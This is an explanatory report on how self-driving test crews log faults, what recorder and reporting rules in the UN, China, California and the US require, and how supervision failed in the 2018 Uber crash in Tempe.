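| Confidence | Sure that the lane was clear, because both crew members looked. The van's distance is an estimate. The shadow as cause is a guess | Not given |

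The poor entry would mislead an engineer. "Took over" suggests that the system switched off, but it stayed on, so a search of the log for switch-offs would find nothing. "Phantom braking" implies that nothing was there, but the car may have detected a piece of tyre that the crew missed. "Again" is useless without a reference to the earlier event.

Filling in ten fields by hand for every fault would be too much work on a long drive. The car's data can supply the time, place, version and mode as soon as someone sets a marker. The log will also give the exact speeds, so the crew's estimates only need to be good enough to identify the event.

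The expected behaviour matters most, because it shows why the event was a fault. "Braked to 78 km/h" could describe excellent driving. A reviewer may be able to judge that from the video, but the crew may have noticed something outside the cameras' view. The confidence field keeps engineers from mistaking a guess about the cause for a fact as they pass the entry along.

### What recorders must store

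Lawmakers require recorders mainly to explain crashes and determine who was responsible, so they may store much less than a developer's test log. An event data recorder, the ordinary crash recorder, keeps a few seconds of data on the car's movement from around the time of an impact. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records whether the software or a person was driving. According to TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a DSSAD must also keep its data for a set period, let authorised parties retrieve the data in a standard format, and prevent tampering.

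| Rule or standard | Vehicles or systems | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function | In force |
| Draft UN Regulation No. 185 | Automated driving systems in general | Not yet in force |
| GB 44497-2024, China | Cars, vans, buses and lorries with automated driving | In force since 1 January 2026 for newly approved models |
| GB 47955-2026, China | Supervised driver assistance | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
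| SAE J3197 | Automated driving systems | Voluntary |
| AVSC practice of 2020 | Vehicles designed for Level 4 or 5 driving | Voluntary |

Under Regulation No. 157, the recorder makes a time-stamped entry when the system switches on or off, issues a takeover request or begins an emergency manoeuvre. The entries show that a driver overrode the system, but not whether the driver was right to. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the talks on these rules, lists the recorder requirements as complete in its *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*.

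The newer Regulation No. 185 covers automated driving much more broadly. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved it in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do, so it can't enter into force before late January 2027.

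UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* calls for both a list of time-stamped events and continuous measurements around a trigger such as a collision. The events include switching the system on or off, leaving the operating limits and falling back to a safe state. The measurements include the car's movements and sensor information. A correction to the draft regulation, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), proposed making camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after.

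Many faults that interest a test crew would not set off such a trigger. At its March 2026 meeting, the UN recorder group still wanted to clarify what a "near miss" is and how recording one would improve safety, according to notes listed by GlobalAutoRegs. Until its members agree, a recorder may save only a few time stamps when a car frightens its passengers but hits nothing.

China's GB 44497, *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2024), sets stricter requirements for some vehicles. It distinguishes two types of recorder. Type I saves data on particular events, including impacts and moments when the system requests braking harder than 5 m/s². Type II records whenever the system is on. Cars and light vans may have either, but buses and heavier lorries must have Type II.

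In the sample entry, the car slowed by 32 km/h in two seconds, averaging about 4.4 m/s². If the system never requested more than 5 m/s², a Type I recorder would not treat the braking as a collision risk, even though the van behind had to brake. A Type II recorder would record the whole episode. SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity, Software Updates, and Automated Driving Data* explains that China wanted data for reconstructing accidents and deciding liability, and that Regulation No. 157 influenced its standard.

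The voluntary American guidance has a similar purpose. SAE wrote J3197 partly because the automated system may be the only source of information about a collision when nobody is driving. J3197 sets a minimum list of data and a common format. It also recommends recording data from impact and rollover sensors for up to 250 milliseconds after a crash, since sensors may fail. AVSC (2020), the consortium's practice on data collection, recommends 39 data elements for Levels 4 and 5.

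*A Model for the Design of Automated Vehicle Event Data Recorders* (2025) argues that existing recorder standards lack detailed design requirements for the different levels of automation. A recorder that meets every rule may therefore still miss most of the faults in a day of testing, so the developer has to design its own log.

### What an owner can record and obtain

The owner of a car with supervised driver assistance can record what was visible and audible, but usually not what the software detected. A dashcam with a microphone captures most of what the owner can record. If the owner says "braked for nothing, clear road" aloud, the recording contains the event, the time and the explanation. Passengers should know that the dashcam records sound.

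Many dashcams continuously record over old footage and save a clip at the press of a button. Tesla's built-in camera can save the last ten minutes when the driver sounds the horn, but the horn may alarm other drivers on a motorway. The owner should photograph the software version before leaving, switch off automatic updates for the trip if the car allows it, and complete the fault entries at each stop. A passenger can take notes during the drive.

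Getting data out of the car is harder. In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes crash-recorder data the property of the car's owner or lessee, but a crash recorder is little use for a fault that didn't lead to a crash. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to much of the data those products generate. That right doesn't cover everything the manufacturer derives from the data, so an owner may be able to find out that the car braked but not why.

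UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for automated cars to show on their own screens when the system was switched on and off, and to make the stored data retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard. It covers automated driving systems, so owners of Level 2 cars would not benefit directly.

China is extending recording requirements to driver assistance. Its national standard for combined driver-assistance systems, GB 47955, includes baseline requirements for data recording (Gasgoo, *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*, 2026). The standard will affect many drivers, because 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 had such systems (Li, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*, 2026). In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court said that judges may order manufacturers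 and others who control driver-assistance data to produce it when the court needs it to find the cause of a crash (*Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, 2026, an online guide), but this does not help an owner who only wants to understand a strange manoeuvre.

More recording can also work against the owner. OICA and CLEPA have proposed that crash recorders keep driver monitoring warnings from the 240 seconds before a collision, according to a document listed by GlobalAutoRegs. Investigators would then know whether the car had warned the driver to pay attention. An owner who wants evidence of the car's faults would still need a separate recording.

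### How a log misleads

The number of faults in a log depends on the crew's recording habits as well as on the car's performance. Crews probably most often leave out faults that needed no intervention. If the car brakes for a shadow and recovers before anyone moves, the crew may not write it down because they have no intervention to explain. Telling the crew to mark every surprise helps, but the developer also needs to know how many faults the crew still misses.

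To estimate how many faults the crew missed, a reviewer can watch a random sample of the video without seeing the crew's markers. Suppose the crew marked 9 faults in the sample and the reviewer found 10, including 6 that the crew had marked. The crew caught 6 of the reviewer's 10, so its 9 markers are probably about 60% of the total. That suggests 15 faults (9 × 10 ÷ 6), compared with 13 on the two lists combined. The method assumes that the crew and the reviewer miss faults independently, but both tend to overlook subtle ones, so the true number is probably higher.

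Crews also record fewer faults as they tire, so a log with eight faults before lunch and two in the evening doesn't by itself show that the car drives better at dusk. Automatic triggers work the same way all day, which makes them a useful comparison. If the crew's markers fall from six to two per 100 km while hard-braking triggers stay at three on similar roads, the change is more likely in the crew than in the car. An entry of "no faults noticed" at each stop where that applies also helps to distinguish a stretch with no noticed faults from an hour when nobody wrote anything.

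Different people give the same fault different names. If one test driver writes "phantom braking" and another writes "hesitation", an engineer who searches for the first term will miss the second report. A short list of labels reduces the problem if the labels describe what the car did rather than the supposed cause. The developer can test the list by asking two people to label the same clips separately.

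Raw agreement can overstate how consistently people label faults, because some matches occur by chance. Suppose two people sort 20 clips into "unnecessary braking" and "hesitation" and agree on 16, or 80%. If each used the first label for 14 clips and the second for 6, they would agree on 58% by chance alone (0.7² + 0.3²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. Here it is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. The two people achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance, so the labels need clearer definitions.

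False memories are the hardest of these problems to notice, because an invented detail feels the same as a real one. Two hours after the braking, a test driver may falsely remember checking the mirror first, because careful drivers do that. A driver who has heard a colleague blame the shadow may remember seeing it before the car slowed.

The crew should therefore dictate its account before watching the replay, then compare it with the log and the cabin video. It should enter any corrections in a separate field and leave the original account unchanged. If the crew's late accounts are often wrong about speeds or the order of events, the engineers should give less weight to details that no camera or sensor can confirm.

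## Sorting the faults afterwards and reporting them

The car returns to base with the crew's markers and notes, which list the moments when something seemed wrong. Engineers have to work out what happened each time, decide which faults matter most and repair them. The developer must also report some of the events to the authorities, who define them differently from the engineers and from one another.

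### From markers to faults

In the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's scheme, the crew meets engineers and test staff after every trip or shift. They discuss whether the drive met its objectives, how the system performed and anything the crew had not seen before. They also check that the record covers every unplanned intervention and its outcome. A separate team reviews the new and unusual cases. On a drive of several days, the crew can hold the meeting by phone each evening, while they still remember why they pressed the button.

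Suppose the crew comes back with 30 markers. Six turn out to be accidental presses or good driving that surprised someone, and the other 24 record nine different faults. The engineers should group the duplicates but note how many times each fault occurred, because one that occurred eight times in two days probably needs attention before one that occurred once.

Grouping faults by label alone is risky. The car may brake unnecessarily at one bridge because of a shadow and at another because its radar picks up an overhead sign. If the engineers file both under "unnecessary braking" and fix the shadow problem, they may close the report while the car still brakes for signs. A drift towards an exit and a wobble in roadworks can also look unrelated even though the software misread old lane markings both times. The groups should stay provisional until someone has found each fault's cause in the log.

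### Rating severity and likelihood

The car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, rates a hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could avoid the harm. The rating depends on what could plausibly happen, so a fault that hurt nobody on this trip can still rank high.

For a prototype, the third factor depends on whether the engineers count the test driver. A drift that a test driver easily corrects may be acceptable in a supervised test but unacceptable in a car with nobody at the wheel. It therefore makes sense to rate each fault twice, once to decide whether supervised testing can continue and once to decide whether the car is ready to drive alone.

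The team has to calculate how likely each fault is to cause harm. For example, if the car brakes for one bridge shadow in 40 and passes 20 such bridges a day, it brakes for a shadow about every second day. If another vehicle is dangerously close behind one time in ten, a dangerous case occurs about every 20 days. If the car also drifts at one worn exit in five, meets one such exit a day, and would hit the barrier in one uncorrected drift in 20, it would crash about every 100 days without a monitor. The braking is dangerous five times as often, but hitting a barrier at motorway speed may well be worse than a knock from behind. The team should agree how to weigh these two risks before it knows which repair is cheaper.

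A fault can also seem rare to one crew but be frequent across a fleet. With 50 cars on similar roads, the dangerous braking would happen more than twice a day.

### Replaying the scene without the intervention

To estimate what the car would have done without an intervention, engineers rerun the software on the recorded scene in simulation, leaving out the test driver's action. The estimate depends heavily on what they assume about everyone else on the road.

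In the sample log entry, the car braked for a bridge shadow and the test driver pressed the accelerator at about 78 km/h. Suppose that the car would otherwise have kept braking at the same 4.4 m/s² down to 50 km/h, and that the van was 30 metres behind when the braking began.

The simplest replay makes the van repeat its recorded movements. The real van slowed only briefly because the real car soon sped up again. In the replay, the car is still doing 50 km/h when the van speeds up, so the van runs into it. This crash is an artefact, since a real driver would have seen the slow car and kept braking. The method can also hide a crash. If the recorded van had changed lanes because of something the test driver did, the replay would still move it out of the way, even though the test driver's action is no longer part of the scene.

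The alternative is to give the van a simulated driver who reacts. If both vehicles slow by the same amount, Δ*v*, the van closes in by

*d* = Δ*v* × *r* + Δ*v*²/2*b* − Δ*v*²/2*a*

where *r* is the van driver's reaction time, *b* the van's deceleration and *a* the car's. Here Δ*v* is 16.7 m/s. If the van brakes at 6 m/s² after one second, it closes in by 8 metres and stays 22 metres clear. If its driver takes 2.5 seconds, it needs 33 metres and has only 30. The result changes from safe to crash at a reaction time of about 2.3 seconds, and the recording can't show how quickly that driver would have reacted to a longer slowdown.

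Engineers should simulate the scene with many driver reaction times and report the share of runs that end in a crash. A "no contact" result from a single run depends mostly on which driver they chose to simulate, and a developer that wants a good record has a reason to choose an attentive one.

The replay can also misrepresent how the car itself would have behaved. Recorded camera pictures show the view only from the path the car took. Once the simulated car leaves that path, the software needs artificial pictures, and if these lack the low sun or worn paint that caused the error, the fault may not recur. Reviewers can check whether the simulation reproduces the fault up to the takeover. If it doesn't, its forecast of the following seconds is unreliable.

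### Repair, retest and the next crew

After the debriefing, the team may investigate an issue, retest it, send it for further development or leave it until the next software version. A fix should first pass a replay of the original scene with variations in speed, light and traffic. Regression tests then check whether the fix has caused new faults. For example, software changed to ignore shadows more readily may also ignore a dark object on the road. The car can then return to the closed course and, if it performs well there, to the road where the fault occurred.

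A few clean passes are weak evidence that an update has fixed a fault. If the old software drifted at one worn exit in five, it would have passed ten without drifting about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Bringing that chance below 5% takes 14 clean passes, or 299 for a fault that occurs once in 100 passes. Engineers therefore rely on simulation and staged scenes for rare faults, despite their weaknesses.

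Until the retest is complete, the team should put the fault on the list of known limitations for the next crew's briefing. The entry should include where to expect the fault and what to do, but not the suspected cause. A useful entry might be: "May drift right at exits with worn markings. Seen four times in version 4.2.1. Hands on the wheel from 300 metres before the exit. Repair under test in 4.2.2." The team should delete the entry only when the repaired version is in the car the crew will drive.

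### California's disengagement reports

From 2014 until 2026, California required companies that tested self-driving cars to report their disengagements. People commonly use the word for any switch from automated to manual driving, but the legal definition was narrower. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, gives the legal definition: a deactivation counted if it followed a detected failure of the technology, or if the "safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take manual control immediately. For driverless cars, the definition covered deactivations required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

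Companies filed these reports once a year, so an event could be more than a year old when the state learned of it. The reports had to include the miles driven and the reason for each disengagement.

The word "requires" was hard to apply. A test driver who brakes because a lorry seems about to change lanes doesn't know whether safety required it, and often nobody can be sure afterwards. One company could report every such takeover, while another could report only those it judged necessary after running a simulation. Google's first report, for September 2014 to November 2015, listed 341 disengagements, although its cars left automated mode many thousands of times a year. Test drivers had initiated 69 of the 341, and Google estimated from replays that 13 of those would have ended in contact with something. The same cars therefore had 13, 341 or thousands of disengagements, depending on the definition.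 The consortium avoids the term "disengagement" because people use it so loosely.

Journalists nevertheless divided miles by disengagements and ranked the companies. In the reports for 2019, Baidu ranked above Waymo, with 18,050 miles per disengagement against 13,219. But Baidu reported only six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, while Waymo reported 110 in 1.45 million. With so few events, the plausible range for Baidu's figure, allowing only for chance, is about 8,300 to 49,000 miles. Readers therefore could not tell from these figures which company was ahead, even if both had counted disengagements in the same way.

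The rankings also ignored where the cars drove. A company could improve its position by testing on an empty motorway instead of in a city centre, although its engineers would learn more in the city. It could also improve its position by telling its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which is dangerous.

### The system-failure reports that replaced them

California adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026. Instead of disengagements, a company must now report each time a test driver took over, or brought the car to a safe stop, in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The California DMV defines this as a malfunction, in the automated system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that keeps the automated system from "reliably performing its portion" of the driving task on a sustained basis. The definition includes cases in which the system's driving is "degraded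 or inhibited".

Reports are due monthly, on the first business day on or after the 15th of the following month. The reporting requirement began 120 days after the rules took effect, which was 26 August 2026 if counted from the day of adoption. Each entry gives the date, the time, the location to within about ten metres, and the cause in language a non-technical person can follow. A company with no failures must report that too.

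Other data now go to the state too:

| Data | Who reports when testing | When |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in automated mode, for each vehicle | All companies with a testing permit | Monthly |
| Hard braking by the system | All companies with a testing permit | Monthly, by the 30th |
| Immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it | Companies with a driverless testing permit | Monthly |
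| Collisions | All companies with a testing permit | On the federal timetable |
| Police notices of alleged traffic violations | The company that receives one | Within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent |

Hard braking means the system slows the car by at least 3 m/s, at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The company must state what the system identified as the reason for braking, and can answer "no recognized object". These answers should reveal many cases of braking for shadows, though gentler cases, such as the one in the sample log entry, may fall below the threshold.

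According to the California State Assembly, companies that already offer a commercial service must now also supply these data, except for the braking reports. The state previously required neither disengagement nor crash reports from them. The monthly failure reports from testing cover only cars with a test driver, and nearly half of the more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025 were driverless. For those miles, the state must rely on the immobilisation and braking reports.

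### Whether disengagements were worth reporting

In April 2025, the California DMV proposed to keep disengagement reports, make them monthly and extend them to any deactivation that the test driver thought appropriate. It said the reports could show where the system has difficulty. By December it had dropped the proposal. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that stakeholders wanted system failures reported instead, to avoid the burden of reporting routine deactivations. In its final explanation, the department said that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

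In that final explanation, the California DMV misdescribes the old rule. It says companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary and routine ones, but the rule did not cover a switch to manual driving for a lunch stop, and it covered a precautionary takeover only if safe operation required one. The description is much closer to the department's April 2025 proposal, although even that exempted planned tests and arrivals at the geographic edge of the operating area. Some companies may well have reported more than the old rule required, in which case the description would fit the reports the department received. As a description of the rule, though, it makes the old reports sound less relevant to safety than they were meant to be.

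The department has a strong case against the rankings. The count depends on how each company interprets "requires" and how nervous each driver is, so it can't show which car is safer. Dropping the count also removes a reason to discourage takeovers, since a careful test driver who brakes early no longer hurts the company's record.

The case against collecting the data at all is weaker. A precautionary takeover means that a trained person, watching this car on this road, no longer trusted it to handle the situation. One judgement may be mistaken, but 40 at the same type of junction would deserve a regulator's attention. Takeovers are also far more common than malfunctions or crashes, so a change in their rate shows up sooner. If the rate doubles after a software update while the company's routes and instructions to drivers stay the same, something has probably gone wrong.

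The new data also cover some errors better than others. Reports of hard braking and immobilisation show when a car overreacts or stops and cannot continue. But when a car fails to react, for example to a queue ahead, the test driver brakes instead, so there is no hard braking by the system, no immobilisation and no crash. The state learns of the failure only if the company regards it as a malfunction.

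Whether the system has malfunctioned is open to argument, because software can work as designed and still misjudge a situation. One company could say that a single misread lane marking does not prevent the system from driving reliably on a sustained basis. Another could say that a car heading for the wrong exit is plainly driving in a degraded way. Companies therefore still have to make a judgment under the new rule, but about whether the system malfunctioned rather than whether safety required the takeover.

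The new rule does require companies to report every system failure, so they can no longer omit one because a simulation predicted a favourable outcome. The state could have applied the same condition to precautionary takeovers and put them in a separate category, with a warning against comparing companies. That would have kept the information but required more paperwork.

### The federal crash-reporting order

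The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, collects reports of crashes, not of takeovers as such. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has been in force since 16 June 2025 and applies to the manufacturers and operators on an attached list. It covers a crash if the driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash was over. A test driver taking the wheel just before impact therefore doesn't exempt the company from reporting.

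A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag went off. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needed towing. Less serious crashes of cars with these systems go into a report due on the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, the company has to report a crash only if its car was the sole vehicle involved or struck something, so it need not report a small dent from a driver who rolled into the back of its car.

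The 2025 amendment loosened earlier reporting requirements. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes and had to file a monthly report even when nothing had happened. NHTSA found that its own follow-up often began several days later anyway. It expects the changes to cut yearly paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208. The order runs for three years from its issue in April 2025, and the agency has asked to extend its approval to collect the data.

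The reports have limits as evidence. A company may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the details an outsider would most want to know: the software version, the description of the crash and whether the car was within its operating limits. NHTSA also acknowledges that under earlier versions of the order, companies reported some driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems and vice versa.

### Ten events from one drive

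Suppose a Level 4 prototype with a test driver covers the 800 miles of Interstate 5 from San Diego to the Oregon border in two days. This example has more events than a real drive should. "Arguable" marks the events that two honest companies could disagree about.

| Event | Old disengagement rule | New system-failure rule | Federal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The test driver switches to manual driving for a planned rest stop | No | No | No |
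| 2. The car brakes from 70 to 50 mph at 6 m/s² for a bridge shadow and recovers by itself | No | No | No |
| 3. The car drifts towards an exit without warning, and the test driver steers it back | Yes | Arguable | No |
| 4. A laser scanner fails, the system requests a takeover and the test driver takes over | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. The test driver brakes because a lorry seems about to swerve; a replay predicts no contact | Arguable | No | No |
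| 6. Heavy rain is forecast ahead, and the test driver takes over in good time | No | No | No |
| 7. The test driver's knee knocks the wheel and switches the system off | No | No | No |
| 8. The car clips a plastic barrel at roadworks, causing $300 of damage, and drives on | No | No | Yes, monthly |
| 9. Another car rolls into the stationary prototype, causing $600 of damage; the system stays on and pulls over | No | No | No |
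| 10. The planning software freezes during a merge and the test driver takes over; 12 seconds later a lorry scrapes the car, causing $5,000 of damage but no injury | Yes | Yes | Yes, monthly |
| **Total** | **3 or 4** | **2 or 3** | **2** |

The three totals are close, but they include different events. Only the merge is in all three. The federal total includes the barrel because the car hit something, but neither state total does because nobody took over. The rain does not count as a system failure because California's definitions treat leaving the operating limits as a separate reason for a takeover.

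If the old rule had covered any deactivation, as the department wrote, its total would have been seven (events 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10). The same car on the same drive would then have averaged 114 miles per disengagement, compared with 200 or 267 under the actual wording.

California's other new reports include some of what the failure count leaves out. The shadow braking counts as a hard-braking event, and the state receives copies of the federal crash reports. In all, the state would learn of events 2, 4, 8 and 10, and perhaps of the drift, depending on how the company interprets the word "malfunction". The drift may be the most valuable of the ten events for the engineers, because the system gave no warning and a repair could prevent a crash.

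### What driver assistance escapes

California's testing rules cover only Levels 3 to 5, so the maker of a supervised driver-assistance system doesn't have to file these reports with the state. The rules can still cover a car that can't yet drive itself if its maker designed it to eventually reach Level 3 or above. The department may use demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage to decide whether the rules apply.

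The federal order covers Level 2 only for serious crashes, those involving a death, a trip to hospital, a struck pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag deployment. Since June 2025, a tow-away has no longer been enough by itself, and crashes that only damage property are exempt whatever the cost of the damage. If all ten events had happened to an owner using driver assistance, the manufacturer would have had nothing to report. If an airbag had gone off in the scrape with the lorry, the manufacturer would have had to send NHTSA one report within five days.

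NHTSA states that the order requires companies to report crashes and places no reporting obligations on individual owners and drivers. A manufacturer must report a qualifying crash once it has notice of it, even if that notice is an unverified customer complaint or news story. An owner who tells the manufacturer about such a crash can therefore trigger a report. The duty also covers companies that sell add-on systems, including comma.ai, whose openpilot software adds driver assistance to existing cars. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that NHTSA opened an investigation into the company in September 2026 after five crashes into stopped vehicles.

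The regulator, NHTSA, relies on owners to voluntarily report faults that end without a serious crash, and it considers these reports when it looks for defects. A dashcam clip with the time, place and software version is far more useful to it than a complaint that the car "keeps braking for nothing".

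## How supervision failed in Tempe in 2018 and in later crashes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and was looking down until about a second before the impact.

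The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to establish their causes and does not assign blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest account of the crash and draws on the car's logs, cabin video and records from Vasquez's phone.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. It was on the second lap of an 11-mile test route that Vasquez had completed 73 times with the system on. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert and switched itself off. Vasquez took the wheel three seconds later, labelled the event on the display and switched the system back on. It gave her no further signal to respond to until the last moment before the crash.

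| Time before impact | Speed | What the software did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 44 mph | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down |
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Detected her by radar and classed her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 s | 45 mph | Classed her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
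| 2.6 s | 45 mph | Classed her as a bicycle, at first stationary, then moving along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Classed her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Recognised an emergency and held back braking | Looked up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown | Eyes on the road |
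| 0.02 s | 39 mph | Switched off | Turned the wheel to the left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. It then predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a pedestrian crossing, although its test drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing so. The system reported no failure during the trip, so the fault was silent.

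An attentive test driver could probably have prevented Herzberg's death. The car came out of a bend 74 metres and 3.9 seconds before it hit her. Under full braking, which police measured at about 9 m/s² on that road, it could have stopped in 22 metres. That left the driver 52 metres, or 2.6 seconds, to see her and reach the brake. The NTSB's more cautious calculation allowed 1.9 seconds. A driver who reacted in 1.14 seconds, the average in studies of real cars, would have stopped 29 metres short of her. One who took 2.72 seconds, the average across all kinds of study, would still have hit her, but at about 15 mph.

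Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found it considerably brighter than the car's video suggests. A police officer driving slowly towards the crash site could see a colleague in clothes similar to Herzberg's from 194 metres away. In the video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, which seems to support what Vasquez told police, according to ABC15, that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". Anyone who judges a monitor's reactions from a night-time recording may therefore be too lenient.

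### The safeguards that were missing

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber programmed the system to hold back hard braking. The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. This delay also gave the test driver time to take over, but the system did not alert the driver when the delay began. If the danger remained after that second, the car braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. If a collision was unavoidable, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently.

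Uber wanted to stop an immature system from braking hard for hazards that did not exist. The concern was reasonable, since a car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. But the rule made the test driver the main defence in an emergency, and the car did not alert her when one began.

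Even if the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds, without the one-second delay, a rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph, because the braking could build up only slowly. Uber later allowed the braking to build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving the car. Uber and Volvo explained that their radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the Volvo system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

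Volvo's simulation may be optimistic, because it assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at the top of the system's 43 mph range for detecting pedestrians. But when the British research centre Thatcham Research repeated the scene on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car also had a co-driver, who labelled events on a laptop. Uber then removed the co-driver, which allowed it to run more cars, and gave the test driver a tablet that made labelling easier. Vasquez, who had begun her training as a co-driver, now had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, take over in an emergency, and label unusual events.

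Test drivers labelled events outside the car, odd behaviour by the system and problems with equipment. While the car was moving, the tablet accepted only labels that took one or two touches. After an intervention, it showed two icons for ten seconds, "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation and "Autonomy" for one that was merely odd. The test driver was to press one if possible, and report the details to a supervisor after stopping or finishing the route. This was a sensible way to limit distraction, but the only person watching the road still had to look away from it. There was also no longer a colleague in the car who could notice a test driver using a phone.

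Uber had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 test drivers breaking its ban on phones, and it dismissed nine and retrained nine. Finding that many with so few checks gave Uber good reason to check regularly.

Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. Nobody has established whether she had used her phone during laps before that night. If she had used it on all 73 laps, a supervisor who watched one lap in 20, chosen at random, would have had about a 2% chance (0.95⁷³) of never seeing it. If she had used it on only the last ten, the chance would have been about 60%.

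### Causes and repairs

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of test drivers, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

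The investigators ruled out fatigue. Vasquez had been driving or supervising for only about 45 minutes that evening, so limits on hours at the wheel, which matter on a long drive, would not have prevented this crash.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed nine months later with many changes:

- two people in each car, with the one in the driver's seat responsible only for watching the road and taking over;
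- a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor;
- a limit of four hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two, where it had previously allowed ten hours of driving;
- Volvo's warning and braking systems left on during automated driving;
- hard braking without the one-second delay, even if it could only soften a collision.

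Uber also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and to expect pedestrians to cross anywhere. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. This is Uber's own result, and it does not show how the new software would handle other unusual situations. Uber also reported that false alarms had not increased after it removed the braking delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

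### The criminal case and the dispute over blame

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison. On 28 July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. Judge David Garbarino accepted the plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. According to ABC15, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she met the conditions. Prosecutors had announced in 2019 that they found no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

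The evidence against Vasquez is strong. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. On the lap before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

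She told investigators that her own phone was in her bag and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The cabin video, the tablet's log and the streaming records all contradict her account. The video shows her putting a phone in the console before the drive, and the tablet recorded no touches after the alert 19 minutes before the crash. The phone was out of the camera's view once it was in the console, so nobody can show exactly what was on the screen at each glance.

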